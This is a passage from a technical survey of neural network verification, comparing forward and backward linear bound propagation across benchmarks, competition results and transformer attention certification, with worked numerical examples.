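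DeepZ and DeepPoly differ in their slope rule. DeepPoly uses the same rule as CROWN, so the 21% and 26% gains in certified change that Zhang and colleagues measured for CROWN over Fast-Lin also hold for DeepPoly over DeepZ.

On the example network the ranking depends on the measure. Each method here uses its own intermediate bounds.

| Method | Lower bound on f | Upper bound on f | Width |
|---|---|---|---|
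| IBP | −56 | 32 | 88 |
| DeepZ | −60.6 | 52.6 | 113.2 |
| DeepPoly | −78 | 24.3 | 102.3 |
| Full backward propagation, slope 0 | −42 | 24.3 | 66.3 |

DeepPoly has a narrower interval than DeepZ, but DeepZ has the better lower bound. IBP has the narrowest interval of the three. A table of average widths could therefore rank two verifiers in the opposite order to a table of verified margins, though one small network can't show whether this is typical.

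### IBP against backward propagation on one model

Lyu and colleagues came close to a controlled test by running IBP and the linear methods on the same networks with the same slope rules. With slope 0, the methods hardly differed on a network trained with IBP, but the linear methods gave far tighter bounds on normally trained networks.

Le and colleagues (2026) find a similarly large gap on a different kind of network, the decoder of a wireless system that transmits images as radio symbols. The decoder reconstructs the image from noisy symbols. They check whether the mean absolute pixel error stays below a threshold for all symbols in a noise region. They run IBP, DeepPoly and α-CROWN in the same Python library on the same graphics card. α-CROWN repeats full backward propagation several times, using gradient steps to adjust the slopes.

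The main comparison uses a five-layer convolutional decoder with 143,400 parameters that takes 256 complex symbols, or 512 real numbers, as input. Ten images, five noise levels and seven thresholds from 0.25 to 0.40 give 350 instances. Le and colleagues describe the input region in two ways, for a total of 700.

| Method | Instances verified | Time per query |
|---|---|---|
| IBP | 0 | not reported |
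| DeepPoly | 211 | about 0.10 s |
| α-CROWN | 211 | about 0.11 s |

IBP's intervals are clearly too wide here, but the table doesn't show how much of DeepPoly's improvement comes from running backward, because DeepPoly also replaces IBP's constant lines with sloped ones. The study omits forward linear propagation and IBP+Backward, which would have separated the two effects.

DeepPoly and α-CROWN verified the same instances, but their bounds may not be equally tight. α-CROWN starts with a pass equivalent to DeepPoly and stops as soon as its bound falls below the threshold. Every instance it verified passed on that first pass. On the others, adjusting the slopes may have tightened the bound, but never enough to cross the threshold.

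The description of the input region mattered far more than the choice between DeepPoly and α-CROWN. After the receiver corrects the signal, a small unknown rotation remains, here up to 10 degrees and the same for all symbols. The simpler description ignores that the rotation is shared and gives each symbol its own interval. The other adds a linear layer before the decoder, with the rotation's two coordinates as inputs, and leaves the independent noise unchanged. Each verifier verified 19 instances with the first description and 192 with the second.

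The dependency problem again explains this result, this time at the input. With the extra layer, a linear method can add up the effects of all 256 symbols on the two shared coordinates before it concretises. A forward linear pass also keeps this dependence through the extra layer because that layer is linear. IBP loses the dependence immediately and verified nothing with either description.

The 211 successes were all on a decoder trained with a penalty on how fast its output can change. Without the penalty, no method verified any instance, and DeepPoly's bound on the error of the large decoder stayed above 1 at every noise level tested. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, as the decoder's final sigmoid suggests, the error cannot exceed 1. IBP's bound would not exceed 1 either, since IBP bounds every sigmoid output between 0 and 1. DeepPoly was therefore looser than IBP on these queries. Intersecting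 its final bounds with IBP's would have lowered its error bound to 1, which is still too high to verify the thresholds in question.

Le and colleagues also tested the certificates on real radios, which gave a check on tightness that a count of verified instances cannot provide. For each of ten images, they sent 30 transmissions and compared the largest observed error with the certified bound. The largest error was between 38% and 65% of the bound. If the link stayed within the certified noise region, the true worst case lies between the largest observed error and the bound, so the bounds were at most 1.5 to 2.6 times the true worst case, depending on the image.

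### Two programs for the same analysis

LeCates and Wu compared Luna with auto_LiRPA on benchmarks from VNN-COMP 2025, the annual neural network verification competition. Luna supports 11 of the 16 benchmarks in the regular track. Both programs ran α-CROWN with 20 optimisation steps and the same learning rate. The next table gives averages on an NVIDIA A100 graphics processor, where both programs finished every instance. Width is averaged over the output dimensions.

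| Benchmark | Instances | Width, Luna | Width, auto_LiRPA | Time, Luna | Time, auto_LiRPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu, collision avoidance | 185 | 863.74 | 879.27 | 3.94 s | 13.06 s |
| Cersyve, control certificates | 12 | 4.27 | 4.38 | 3.79 s | 13.08 s |
| CIFAR-100, photographs | 200 | 4.23 | 4.23 | 13.32 s | 25.37 s |
| Collins RUL, component lifetime | 62 | 35.80 | 35.98 | 2.45 s | 9.33 s |
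| CORA, small images | 60 | 12,073.44 | 12,067.99 | 5.25 s | 11.93 s |
| LinearizeNN, aircraft taxiing | 60 | 43.44 | 48.35 | 4.95 s | 11.92 s |
| MalBeWare, malware | 150 | 5.42 | 5.42 | 2.80 s | 7.70 s |
| MetaRoom, camera motion | 100 | 12.78 | 13.17 | 3.11 s | 9.07 s |
| SafeNLP, sentences | 1,046 | 18.82 | 18.82 | 2.27 s | 8.38 s |
| SAT ReLU, logic formulas | 98 | 58.99 | 58.99 | 2.67 s | 8.92 s |
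| TLLVerifyBench, lattice networks | 32 | 293.12 | 303.24 | 14.45 s | 21.22 s |

These results compare two implementations of full backward propagation, so they do not show how forward and backward propagation compare. That would require results for IBP or IBP+Backward. Luna supports both, but LeCates and Wu report no results for either.

The benchmarks show that implementation affects how tight the bounds are. On LinearizeNN, Luna's intervals are 10% narrower although the analysis is nominally the same. LeCates and Wu attribute such differences to design choices, including that Luna keeps the tightest intermediate bounds found so far. A gap of similar size between two methods implemented in different tools could therefore come from the code rather than the method.

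On CPUs, Luna took 0.47 seconds per SafeNLP instance and auto_LiRPA took 5.10 seconds, but almost all of the difference is start-up time. Starting auto_LiRPA takes about 4.8 seconds, mainly because it has to load Python and PyTorch. On a GPU, Luna was about twice as fast on the CIFAR-100 networks, which give a better comparison of the analysis itself.

Using a GPU helped on larger networks but slowed Luna on small ones. Luna's average time rose from 1.41 seconds on CPUs to 3.94 on the A100 machine for ACAS Xu, and from 0.47 to 2.27 for SafeNLP. These networks are too small to need the extra parallelism. On the CIFAR-100 networks, which have 2.5 to 3.8 million parameters, auto_LiRPA finished only 100 of the 200 instances within 300 seconds without a GPU and Luna finished 170, while both finished all 200 with one.

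A few instances can strongly affect an average. Luna's mean width on MetaRoom was 0.16 on CPUs and 12.78 on the GPU, but the CPU mean covers only the 95 instances that both programs finished. If those 95 had the same widths on both machines, the other five must average about 250 on the GPU and account for almost all of the GPU mean.

Even a full comparison on this set would not have shown which pass is tighter for many of the instances. The SafeNLP and SAT ReLU networks, which account for 1,144 of the 2,005 instances (57%), have a single hidden layer. On such networks, forward and backward linear passes that use the same lines always give the same bounds.

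LeCates and Wu also mention that Luna's test suite checks that CROWN's bounds are at least as tight as IBP's on every test case. This is a good check for slope 0, but with CROWN's own slope rule, a correct program would fail it on the example network unless it intersected the CROWN and IBP bounds.

### The competition results

VNN-COMP has compared complete verification tools every year since 2020. The organisers run every tool themselves on cloud machines of equal cost. A proof or a valid counterexample earns 10 points, and an incorrect answer loses 150. On each benchmark, the organisers scale the points so that the best tool gets 100.

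*The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) ranked α,β-CROWN first, NeuralSAT second and PyRAT third, followed by CORA, NNV, nnenum and SobolBox. The 2026 round had 13 tools and 24 benchmarks in its regular track, so the highest possible score was 2,400. The next table shows the results for that track, as reported in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026). The last column counts only the properties that a tool reported as proved, not counterexamples.

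| Place | Tool | Main source of bounds | Score | Properties proved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | α,β-CROWN | Backward linear | 2,344.0 | 1,982 |
| 2 | Vibecheck | Linear bounds, zonotopes and star sets | 2,278.6 | 1,947 |
| 3 | PyRAT | Forward zonotopes | 1,813.6 | 1,586 |
| 4 | NeuralSAT | Backward linear | 1,725.5 | 1,639 |
| 5 | NNV | Forward star sets | 1,149.5 | 1,028 |
| 6 | CORA | Forward zonotopes | 1,055.5 | 878 |
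| 7 | Bright | Backward linear | 1,000.5 | 1,026 |
| 8 | n2v | Forward star sets, zonotopes and boxes | 984.5 | 632 |
| 9 | SuperSimple | Backward linear | 665.3 | 544 |
| 10 | ACT | Abstract execution, direction not stated | 650.3 | 799 |
| 11 | nnenum | Forward star sets | 489.3 | 683 |
| 12 | SobolBox | Sampling | 450.8 | 204 |
| 13 | Agate | IBP | 0 | 254 |

A star set resembles a zonotope whose error terms must also satisfy linear constraints. These constraints make it more precise, but the tool may have to solve linear programs to compute bounds from it. Some entries in the last column are not proofs, because SobolBox infers its results from samples and NNV has a mode that gives only probabilistic guarantees.

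Ladner and colleagues conclude that the best tools combine linear bound propagation on graphics processors with branch and bound, which splits a problem into smaller ones and bounds each. α,β-CROWN's first place supports this, and it also scored the full 600 points in the extended track of six further benchmarks, ahead of Vibecheck with 574 and PyRAT with 478. But the competition cannot show what adding a backward pass to forward linear propagation would gain, because the ranking doesn't isolate the backward pass and no entrant names forward linear propagation as its main method.

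NeuralSAT, which gets its bounds from auto_LiRPA according to LeCates and Wu, finished ahead of PyRAT in 2025 and behind it in 2026. This reversal is weak evidence for forward zonotopes, because factors other than the direction of bound propagation could explain it. In 2026 NeuralSAT still proved 53 more properties than PyRAT, but it also gave 94 answers that were incorrect or lacked a valid counterexample. PyRAT gave none, and one incorrect answer cancels 15 correct ones. The two reports list the same version of NeuralSAT's code, but PyRAT had moved from a machine without a graphics processor to one with an A10G, and the benchmarks had changed.

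Vibecheck combines linear bounds, zonotopes, star sets, slope optimisation and splitting, so its result does not favour either forward or backward propagation over the other. Its developers built it in two months with the coding assistant Claude Code, and its score came within 3% of the winner's. This suggests that mixing several kinds of bounds can work well, but the report gives no breakdown of what each part contributed.

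### How far a backward pass gets alone

SuperSimple is the most informative entry on this point because it uses only a few simple methods. It searches for a counterexample, then runs CROWN, then α-CROWN, and stops without splitting the problem. Konstantin Kaulen submitted it as a baseline to see how many instances such methods can already solve.

SuperSimple found 1,007 counterexamples, 85% as many as the winner, α,β-CROWN, but proved only 544 properties, or 27% as many, so most of α,β-CROWN's advantage came from proofs. Splitting explains part of that advantage, but α,β-CROWN also had a graphics processor and SuperSimple did not. The statistics also list only 17 benchmarks for SuperSimple, compared with 24 for α,β-CROWN.

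The choice of instances puts the baseline at a further disadvantage. The CIFAR-100 benchmark excludes every image that plain CROWN could verify, and the TinyImageNet benchmark was filtered in a similar way. The vision transformer benchmark excludes instances that a CROWN-like method could easily verify. A low success rate for plain backward propagation on these three sets, which contain 600 instances, is therefore weak evidence of how it performs on ordinary images.

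Another benchmark selects problems by how long α,β-CROWN runs on them. Kaulen ran the tool on 60,000 robustness problems from six certifiably trained networks, and 2,994 were still unsolved after 1,000 seconds. The benchmark takes ten problems from each network, including three that timed out and three that took between 100 and 1,000 seconds. This makes it a good test of progress in complete verification, but it over-represents problems that are hard for α,β-CROWN.

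Relusplitter rewrites a network into an equivalent one in which formerly stable neurons are unstable, so the relaxations introduce more error. A tool's result on these instances therefore depends partly on how well it handles an unfavourable representation of the same function.

Counts of properties proved and benchmark scores each distort the overall results in a different way. SafeNLP supplies 1,080 of the 3,373 regular instances, so its small networks with one hidden layer strongly affect the counts. The scores give every benchmark equal weight, so SafeNLP has the same weight as Cersyve, which has 12 instances. One more success can therefore change a tool's score by about 8 points on Cersyve but only about 0.1 on SafeNLP.

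Some benchmarks exist mainly to catch invalid bounds. SAT ReLU encodes 50 satisfiable and 50 unsatisfiable logic formulas as networks, so the right answers are known in advance. SoundnessBench hides counterexamples that the usual searches are unlikely to find. Without such tests, a tool with bounds that are too narrow to be valid could appear to be the tightest.

### Where forward methods hold up

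Forward methods do best on networks with few inputs, where forward linear propagation takes little computation and splitting the input box is practical. Smaller boxes make more neurons stable, which removes the relaxation gaps where a backward pass would give tighter bounds.

On the example network, the forward linear pass with slope 0 could not prove f + 45 > 0 on the whole box, but it can after two cuts. The first cut splits the box at x₁ = 0, and the second splits the right half at x₂ = 1. On the left half, a₁ is at most 3, so f is at least −24. On the lower right quarter, a₁ is at most 5, so f is at least −40. On the upper right quarter, h₁ lies between 1 and 7, so a₁ is exactly linear and the forward pass gives a lower bound of −42. All three bounds are above −45, so three forward passes prove what Forward+Backward proved on the uncut box. IBP still fails on the upper right quarter,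 where it gives −54, and would need more cuts.

The competition results give some evidence for this pattern. In the extended track, CORA entered only two benchmarks, both built from the five-input ACAS Xu networks. Using forward zonotopes and splitting, it scored 158 out of 200 there, or 79% of α,β-CROWN's score. In the regular track, it averaged 62 out of 100 over the 17 benchmarks its team entered, which include large image classifiers. The comparison is rough because the benchmarks differ in much more than their number of inputs.

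The number of inputs also depends on how the problem is encoded. In MetaRoom, the perturbation is a camera movement along or around a single axis, but the benchmark gives each of the 5,376 pixel values its own interval. As with the radio symbols, this removes the dependence between the inputs before either pass begins. Adding a model of the camera in front of the classifier would restore the dependence and leave one input to split, but the verifier would then have to bound the nonlinear projection from camera position to pixels.

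Splitting input ranges becomes impractical as the number of inputs grows. Halving each range once gives 4 boxes for two inputs and 32 for five, but 2³⁰⁷² for a CIFAR-10 image whose pixels can all change. For large ReLU networks, tools such as PyRAT therefore split on the signs of individual neurons.

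## Transformers: using both directions inside one network

In the networks discussed so far, every nonlinear function takes a single neuron as input. Transformers, the networks behind current language models, also multiply neurons by one another and divide them by sums of other neurons. Their input is a sequence of n positions, usually words, each represented by a vector called an embedding. In a typical verification problem, one word's embedding can move within a small ball, and the task is to determine whether this can change the classification of the sentence.

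### Why attention is hard to bound

Positions exchange information through attention. At each position, three weight matrices turn the current vector into a query, a key and a value. The score sᵢⱼ is the inner product of the query at position i and the key at position j, divided by a constant. The softmax function turns the scores into weights that add up to 1, and the output at position i is the weighted sum of the values:

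aᵢⱼ = exp(sᵢⱼ) / Σₖ exp(sᵢₖ) and outputᵢ = Σⱼ aᵢⱼvⱼ

Both the scores and the outputs are sums of products, and in general both factors are uncertain. The division adds another dependency problem because each exponential appears in both the numerator and the denominator. With two positions whose scores both lie in [0, 1], a weight can be at most e/(e + 1), or 0.73. Interval arithmetic divides the largest numerator, e, by the smallest denominator, 2, and gets 1.36, although no weight can exceed 1.

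*Conic Certification of Transformer Attention* (Ataei, 2026) locates the main difficulty in the product of queries and keys. If the query is fixed, a polynomial-time algorithm can find the exact worst case of one attention head over boxes and ellipsoids. If the query varies too, the problem is NP-hard over boxes, even with two positions.

Attention also makes every position depend on every other, so a backward pass from one neuron through an attention layer produces coefficients for all n positions. This takes a lot of time and memory when the sentence is long.

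### Linear bounds for products and quotients

Let x lie in [lₓ, uₓ] and y in [l_y, u_y]. Then x − lₓ, y − l_y and u_y − y are never negative. Expanding (x − lₓ)(y − l_y) ≥ 0 gives a lower bound on xy, and expanding (x − lₓ)(u_y − y) ≥ 0 gives an upper bound:

l_y x + lₓy − lₓl_y ≤ xy ≤ u_y x + lₓy − lₓu_y

For x in [1, 3] and y in [2, 4], the lower bound is 2x + y − 2 and the upper bound is 4x + y − 4. Over this box, the lower bound has a minimum of 2 and the upper bound has a maximum of 12, which match the minimum and maximum of xy. The product exceeds the lower bound by (x − 1)(y − 2), which is 0 along the edges x = 1 and y = 2 and rises to 4 at the opposite corner, (3, 4).

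Shi and colleagues prove that no other planes have a smaller average gap over the box. That average is a quarter of the product of the two interval widths. Starting from the other corners gives a second pair with the same average gap:

u_y x + uₓy − uₓu_y ≤ xy ≤ l_y x + uₓy − uₓl_y

A plane with a small average gap can still be loose at the point that determines the bound. If x and y both lie in [−1, 1], the first lower plane is −x − y − 1, which falls to −3 at (1, 1), where the product is 1. IBP returns the exact range [−1, 1]. Like a ReLU's lower line of slope 1, the plane can be looser than IBP when concretised alone, but it keeps terms in x and y that may cancel later.

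For a quotient x/y with positive y, Shi and colleagues bound 1/y first and then multiply by x. Bounding the quotient directly is harder because checking the four corners of the box is not enough. When x is positive and fixed, x/y is convex in y, so the gap between x/y and a lower plane can be smallest partway along an edge. The numerical example in their appendix does not show this because its smallest gap is at a corner.

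The exponential and the reciprocal are convex on the ranges that occur here, so the line between the two ends of the curve is an upper bound and any tangent is a lower bound. The tangent to the exponential must also stay positive, because the sum of the exponentials becomes a denominator. A tangent at d is positive at the lower end l only if d < l + 1. The method therefore takes the tangent at the midpoint of the interval or at l + 0.99, whichever is smaller.

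### The combined method, step by step

Shi and colleagues use forward linear propagation inside attention layers and backward linear propagation everywhere else. They divide the transformer into sub-layers, each containing one operation, and compute bounds from the first sub-layer to the last.

1. Before the first attention layer, backward passes run to the input. They give each query, key and value a lower and an upper linear function of the perturbed embeddings.
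2. Inside the attention layer, the method pushes these functions forward through the scores, the exponentials, their sum, the division and the weighted sum of values. It stores two linear functions for each attention output.
3. For each neuron after the attention layer, a new backward pass starts at that neuron and rewrites it through the linear maps and activations before it.
4. The pass stops at the nearest earlier attention layer. It replaces each attention output by its stored lower function if the coefficient is positive and by its stored upper function if the coefficient is negative.
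5. The result is a linear function of the perturbed embeddings. The method concretises it to get the neuron's interval.
6. At the next attention layer, the method repeats the process from step 2, starting from the linear functions it has now computed. The margin is the last neuron it bounds.

Step 4 is the substitution from the earlier proof comparing the two passes. Between two attention layers, the method adds up each neuron's contributions before bounding it. It cannot do this across an attention layer, so contributions of opposite sign that meet inside or before the layer do not cancel. A fully backward pass that uses the same lines and planes is therefore never looser than the combined one.

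In return, the combined method needs far fewer coefficients. Full backward propagation computes a matrix for each pair of sub-layers and each pair of positions, so it needs on the order of m²n² matrices. Outside attention, the value at a position depends only on the same position in the previous sub-layer. Backward passes that stop at attention layers therefore need only on the order of m²n matrices, and the forward part adds on the order of mn.

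With 20 sub-layers and 32 words, these formulas give 409,600 matrices for full backward propagation and 13,440 for the combined method, about 30 times fewer. This assumes only one word varies. Each forward matrix needs a separate block for every perturbed word, so if all 32 words vary and each block counts as one matrix, the reduction falls to a factor of about 12.

### What the ablation measured

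Shi and colleagues compared the combined method with two other versions of their method on the same models, one that propagates forward everywhere and one that propagates backward everywhere. Because full backward propagation is demanding, they reduced the hidden sizes by 75% and perturbed only one word. The models classify the sentiment of restaurant and business reviews (Yelp) or film reviews (SST).

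The table gives the average certified radius, measured as a change to the word's embedding. The ℓ1 norm adds up the absolute changes in all coordinates, the ℓ2 norm is the ordinary distance, and the ℓ∞ norm is the largest change in any coordinate.

| Data and norm | Radius, forward | Radius, fully backward | Radius, combined | Time, forward | Time, fully backward | Time, combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
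| Yelp, ℓ1 | 2.173 | 3.737 | 3.729 | 12.6 s | 141.4 s | 24.0 s |
| Yelp, ℓ2 | 0.599 | 0.947 | 0.946 | 12.4 s | 140.4 s | 26.0 s |
| Yelp, ℓ∞ | 0.084 | 0.136 | 0.136 | 12.6 s | 143.9 s | 26.4 s |
| SST, ℓ1 | 1.592 | 1.961 | 1.961 | 13.7 s | 177.6 s | 26.5 s |
| SST, ℓ2 | 0.366 | 0.439 | 0.439 | 12.6 s | 178.8 s | 24.3 s |
| SST, ℓ∞ | 0.050 | 0.061 | 0.061 | 14.6 s | 181.3 s | 24.3 s |

In the ℓ2 norm, the combined method takes about twice as long as forward propagation and certifies a radius 58% larger on Yelp and 20% larger on SST. Full backward propagation increases the Yelp radius by only another 0.1%, but takes 5.4 times as long as the combined method on Yelp and 7.4 times as long on SST.

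All methods here use the same models and relaxation rules, unlike in most comparisons of tools. Their intermediate bounds still differ, so part of the gain comes from tighter relaxations.

The loss from going forward through attention is tiny here, but it may be larger in deeper models. Shi and colleagues do not report the depth of the reduced models, but the certified radii suggest a single layer. The ℓ2 radius on SST is 0.439, close to the 0.454 that the combined method certifies for a full-size model with one layer and well above the 0.315 for two layers.

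A one-layer transformer with one perturbed word is an easy case for forward propagation. The queries, keys and values are exact linear functions of the perturbed embedding, so the forward pass reaches attention with no gap between its lower and upper bounds. Most attention scores are also linear, because either the query or the key is fixed. In each head, only the perturbed word's score with itself multiplies two uncertain vectors. From the second layer on, every position depends on the perturbed word, and nearly every product has two uncertain factors.

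### How the bounds change with depth

The main comparison covers full-size models with one to three layers, four attention heads, and hidden sizes of 256 in attention and 512 in the feed-forward parts. Each result is an average over ten correctly classified sentences of at most 32 words. Shi and colleagues also searched the whole vocabulary for the nearest word that changes the label, whose distance is an upper limit on the true radius.

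| Data and layers | IBP, ℓ2 radius | Combined, ℓ2 radius | Distance to nearest label-changing word | Combined radius as a share of that distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp, 1 | 3.1 × 10⁻⁴ | 0.483 | 1.005 | 48% |
| Yelp, 2 | 2.2 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.149 | 1.103 | 14% |
| Yelp, 3 | 7.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.072 | 1.090 | 7% |
| SST, 1 | 2.7 × 10⁻⁴ | 0.454 | 0.658 | 69% |
| SST, 2 | 3.8 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.315 | 0.628 | 50% |
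| SST, 3 | 6.7 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.173 | 0.590 | 29% |

On Yelp, as the model grows from one layer to three, IBP's radius shrinks by a factor of about 440,000 and the combined radius by a factor of 6.7. The distance to the nearest label-changing word barely changes, which suggests that the bounds loosen much faster than the models lose robustness. The percentages may understate how tight the bounds are, because a vector that is not the embedding of any word might change the label at a shorter distance.

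Much of the difference from IBP comes from using linear functions at all, so the table does not measure the benefit of a backward pass. IBP also certifies the same radius for all three norms, as expected, since it first encloses the ball in a box. A linear method uses the ball's actual shape when it concretises. On the one-layer Yelp model, the combined method certifies a radius of 1.809 in the ℓ1 norm and 0.043 in the ℓ∞.

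These results depend on a change to the architecture. Layer normalisation in standard transformers subtracts the mean of a vector's entries and divides by their standard deviation, but Shi and colleagues removed the division. Computing the standard deviation involves squares, and the linear lower bound on a square is 0 when the squared quantity can be zero. The lower bound on the standard deviation can then be very small, and dividing by it makes the output bounds very wide.

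With standard normalisation, the one-layer Yelp model has a certified ℓ2 radius of 0.019, while the nearest label-changing word is 15.4 away. The certified radius is about 0.1% of the distance to the nearest such word, compared with 48% for the modified model. The two models have similar accuracy, 91.7% for the standard model and 91.5% for the modified one.

Loose bounds can still help identify which words matter. In each of 100 SST sentences, Shi and colleagues identified the word with the smallest certified radius relative to the size of its embedding. On a sentiment scale from 0 to 4, these words were on average 0.57 points from neutral, compared with 0.47 for words chosen by gradient size. The words with the largest relative radius averaged only 0.01 points from neutral, compared with 0.40 for the words ranked least important by gradient size.

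### DeepT and shared error terms

A forward method can keep some of the dependencies that the combined method loses at attention layers. *Fast and precise certification of transformers* (Bonaert, Dimitrov and colleagues, 2021) introduced DeepT, which propagates zonotopes through the whole transformer. An ordinary zonotope starts from a box because its error terms vary independently, but DeepT's multi-norm zonotopes can also describe ℓ1 and ℓ2 balls.

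Suppose a position attends to two others with weights a and 1 − a, and their values are fixed at (1, 1) and (0, 0). The output is (a, a), so the difference between its coordinates is always 0. A backward pass for this difference reaches the attention outputs with coefficients 1 and −1. The combined method stops there and replaces the first coordinate with the upper function of a and the second with the lower function. If the two functions differ, the resulting upper bound on the difference is too high.

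A fully backward pass and a zonotope both give 0, as they did for v − w in the ReLU example. The zonotope does this without a backward pass because both coordinates contain the same error terms.

Zonotopes are not exact for every step of attention. *Learning from Uncertain Data* notes that there are exact rules for adding zonotopes but not for multiplying them. The product of two weighted sums of error terms contains products of error terms. A verifier can enclose these products in an interval and represent the interval with a new error term. For independent x and y in [−1, 1], this gives the exact range [−1, 1] for xy, where the planes gave a lower bound of −3. But replacing the product with a new error term loses the information about how it depends on x and y.

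The number of error terms also grows quickly. With 32 words, each attention head has 1,024 scores, and nearly all of them can need a new error term from the second layer on. *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* mentions that verifiers occasionally use heuristics to remove some of the terms. Merging the removed terms into independent intervals keeps the bounds valid but loses some of the shared information.

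Bonaert and colleagues report that DeepT certifies average radii 28 times larger than the state of the art. Huang, Wei and colleagues (2026) write in *Parameterized Abstract Interpretation for Transformer Verification* that DeepT is notably more efficient than Shi and colleagues' backward propagation but does not beat its verification results. The two statements probably refer to different baselines, the first to the combined method and the second to full backward propagation. The combined method loses dependencies at every attention layer, so a zonotope method such as DeepT could certify much larger radii in deep models. Full backward propagation avoids this loss but takes far more computation. If the baselines do differ in this way, DeepT is a serious alternative to the combined method, and the 0.1% loss in the ablation is weak evidence of how the combined method performs on deep transformers.

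DeepT can also certify a sentence when an attacker may replace every word with any of its synonyms. Synonym replacement is closer to a real attack on text than a perturbation within a ball around one embedding, which may contain few or no embeddings of actual words. Bonaert and colleagues report a high success rate on sentences for which checking every combination would take 100 to 1,000 times as long as DeepT.

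### Transformer verification in 2026

Recent work keeps the propagation methods and improves the bounds on individual operations. Liu, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement*, start from the two lower planes for xy. Call them P₁ and P₂. Their maximum is a tighter lower bound than either plane, but it is not linear. It can, however, be written with a ReLU:

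max(P₁, P₂) = P₁ + ReLU(P₂ − P₁) ≥ (1 − α)P₁ + αP₂

The inequality replaces the ReLU with its lower line αz, so the slope α mixes the two planes. Shi and colleagues use α = 0. For x and y in [−1, 1], α = ½ gives the constant −1, which is the exact minimum, while either plane alone has a minimum of −3. The same construction works for the upper planes.

Liu and colleagues choose α in two ways. The first applies DeepPoly's area rule to each ReLU, and the second adjusts all the values of α with gradient steps to raise the margin's lower bound. They compared both with Shi and colleagues' combined method on ten models, using 140 problems per model, each of which perturbs one word in the ℓ1 norm. Eight of the models have one, two, three or six layers and a hidden size of 512, and the other two are versions of TinyBERT, a compact four-layer language model.

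With one layer, the three methods certified similar radii. With six layers, the area rule at best certified radii 1.8 times as large as the combined method's, and optimisation at best certified radii 3.6 times as large. The area rule sometimes did worse than the combined method, while optimisation did worse on only one problem. The next table gives the average time to find the largest certified radius.

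| Model and data | Combined method | Area rule | Optimised α |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six layers, SST | 11.38 s | 12.57 s | 973.50 s |
| Six layers, Yelp | 8.05 s | 9.43 s | 673.42 s |
| TinyBERT, SST | 4.30 s | 5.27 s | 281.07 s |
| TinyBERT, Yelp | 2.29 s | 3.34 s | 175.38 s |

Huang and colleagues optimise the same mixtures of planes, but run the backward pass through every layer to the input. They also try tangent planes to a curved bound on the product xy. They argue against minimising the average gap because the proof depends on the gap at the input with the smallest margin. They report that their method verifies 85% of the instances that existing methods cannot verify.

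*Vertex-Softmax* (Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi, 2026) improves the softmax step instead. Suppose each score sⱼ lies in a known interval and the values vⱼ are fixed numbers. Raising sⱼ increases the output when vⱼ is above the current output and decreases it when vⱼ is below. The output is therefore largest when the positions with the largest values have their highest scores and all others have their lowest. After sorting the values, a verifier can check only about n combinations of scores instead of 2ⁿ.

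This gives the tightest bound that the score intervals alone allow. A tighter bound would have to use dependencies between scores, or between scores and values. Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi built the step into a CROWN-style verifier and tested it on small image classifiers with attention. They report that it matches or beats slope optimisation and branch and bound with a fraction of the computation.

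All these networks are small compared with current language models. In 2020, Shi and colleagues left out pre-trained models such as BERT because nobody could verify them tightly. Verification has since progressed to six-layer models and TinyBERT, but the six-layer models still use layer normalisation without the division by the standard deviation.

Ataei handles a larger model by bounding one attention head at a time. He tested all 144 heads of GPT-2 small, a language model from 2019, letting each head's normalised input vectors vary. His method treats the scores and values jointly instead of relaxing one operation after another. Halving the perturbation reduces the error to about a quarter. The bounds were tighter than those of CROWN and α-CROWN on every head, typically by a factor of four to twenty. They apply to each head separately, so they do not certify the output of the whole model.

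## What the combined bound still misses, and how verifiers tighten it

With slope 0, the combined passes certify f ≥ −42 on the example network, although f never falls below −33. Much of this gap of 9 comes from poorly chosen slopes and loose intermediate bounds. The rest comes from relaxing each neuron as a function of its own input z, which ignores how z depends on earlier neurons. In deeper networks, convex relaxations can leave an error even without these faults, because a convex region that contains the points (−1, 0) and (1, 1) of a ReLU's graph must also contain their midpoint (0, ½), which is not on the graph since ReLU(0) = 0.

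The changes in the next table close the gap in steps. Each row keeps the changes from the rows above it, and from the second row on, the final pass uses the best slope for a₂.

| Change | Upper bound on z₁ | Lower bound on f |
|---|---|---|
| All slopes 0 | 28 | −42 |
| Best slope for a₂ in the final pass | 28 | −40.69 |
| Best slope for a₂ in the pass that bounds z₁ | 24.5 | −36.75 |
| True maximum of z₁ supplied from outside | 22 | −33.65 |
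| a₁ bounded as a function of both inputs | 22 | −33 |

### Optimising the slopes

Only one slope affects the lower bound on f in the final pass. The neurons z₁ and a₁ have negative coefficients and take their upper lines, and z₂ is stable. The neuron a₂ has the coefficient 11/4 and takes its lower line αh₂, which gives

f ≥ −(7/4 + 33α/4)x₁ + (11α − 7/8)x₂ − 287/8

The minimum over the box is −42 + 16.5α when the coefficient on x₂ is negative and −38.5 − 27.5α when it is positive. The two expressions are equal at α = 7/88, where the coefficient is zero and the bound is −40.69.

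The same neuron has a slope in the pass that bounds z₁ from above:

z₁ ≤ (14/3 + 6α)x₁ + (7/3 − 8α)x₂ + 35/3

Slope 0 gives the familiar maximum of 28. The best slope is 7/24, where x₂ again drops out and the maximum falls to 24.5. With z₁ in [−36, 24.5], its upper line becomes (49/121)(z₁ + 36), and the final pass reaches

f ≥ −(150/121)a₁ + (317/121)a₂ − 3528/121

The best slope for a₂ is now 175/2536, or about 0.069, and the bound is −36.75.

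α-CROWN searches for such slopes automatically. LeCates and Wu describe the procedure in Luna, which starts from the slopes that CROWN's rule selects. Each step reruns the backward passes, computes how the output bound changes with every slope, and moves the slopes in the direction that tightens it. It then returns any slope outside the range from 0 to 1 to the nearer end.

In the example, the bound rises by 16.5 per unit of slope before the peak and falls by 27.5 after it. Steps of constant length would jump back and forth across the peak. Luna shortens its steps as it goes, which reduces this jumping.

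The best slope for a₂ was 7/24 in one pass and 0.069 in the other, so one shared value would loosen at least one of the two bounds. Luna therefore stores separate slopes for each layer where a backward pass starts, and optimises them together. It also optimises the upper and lower output bounds separately. In the example, a slope of about 0.024 for z₁ restores some of the cancellation that slope 0 removed, and lowers the upper bound on f from 24.29 to 23.93.

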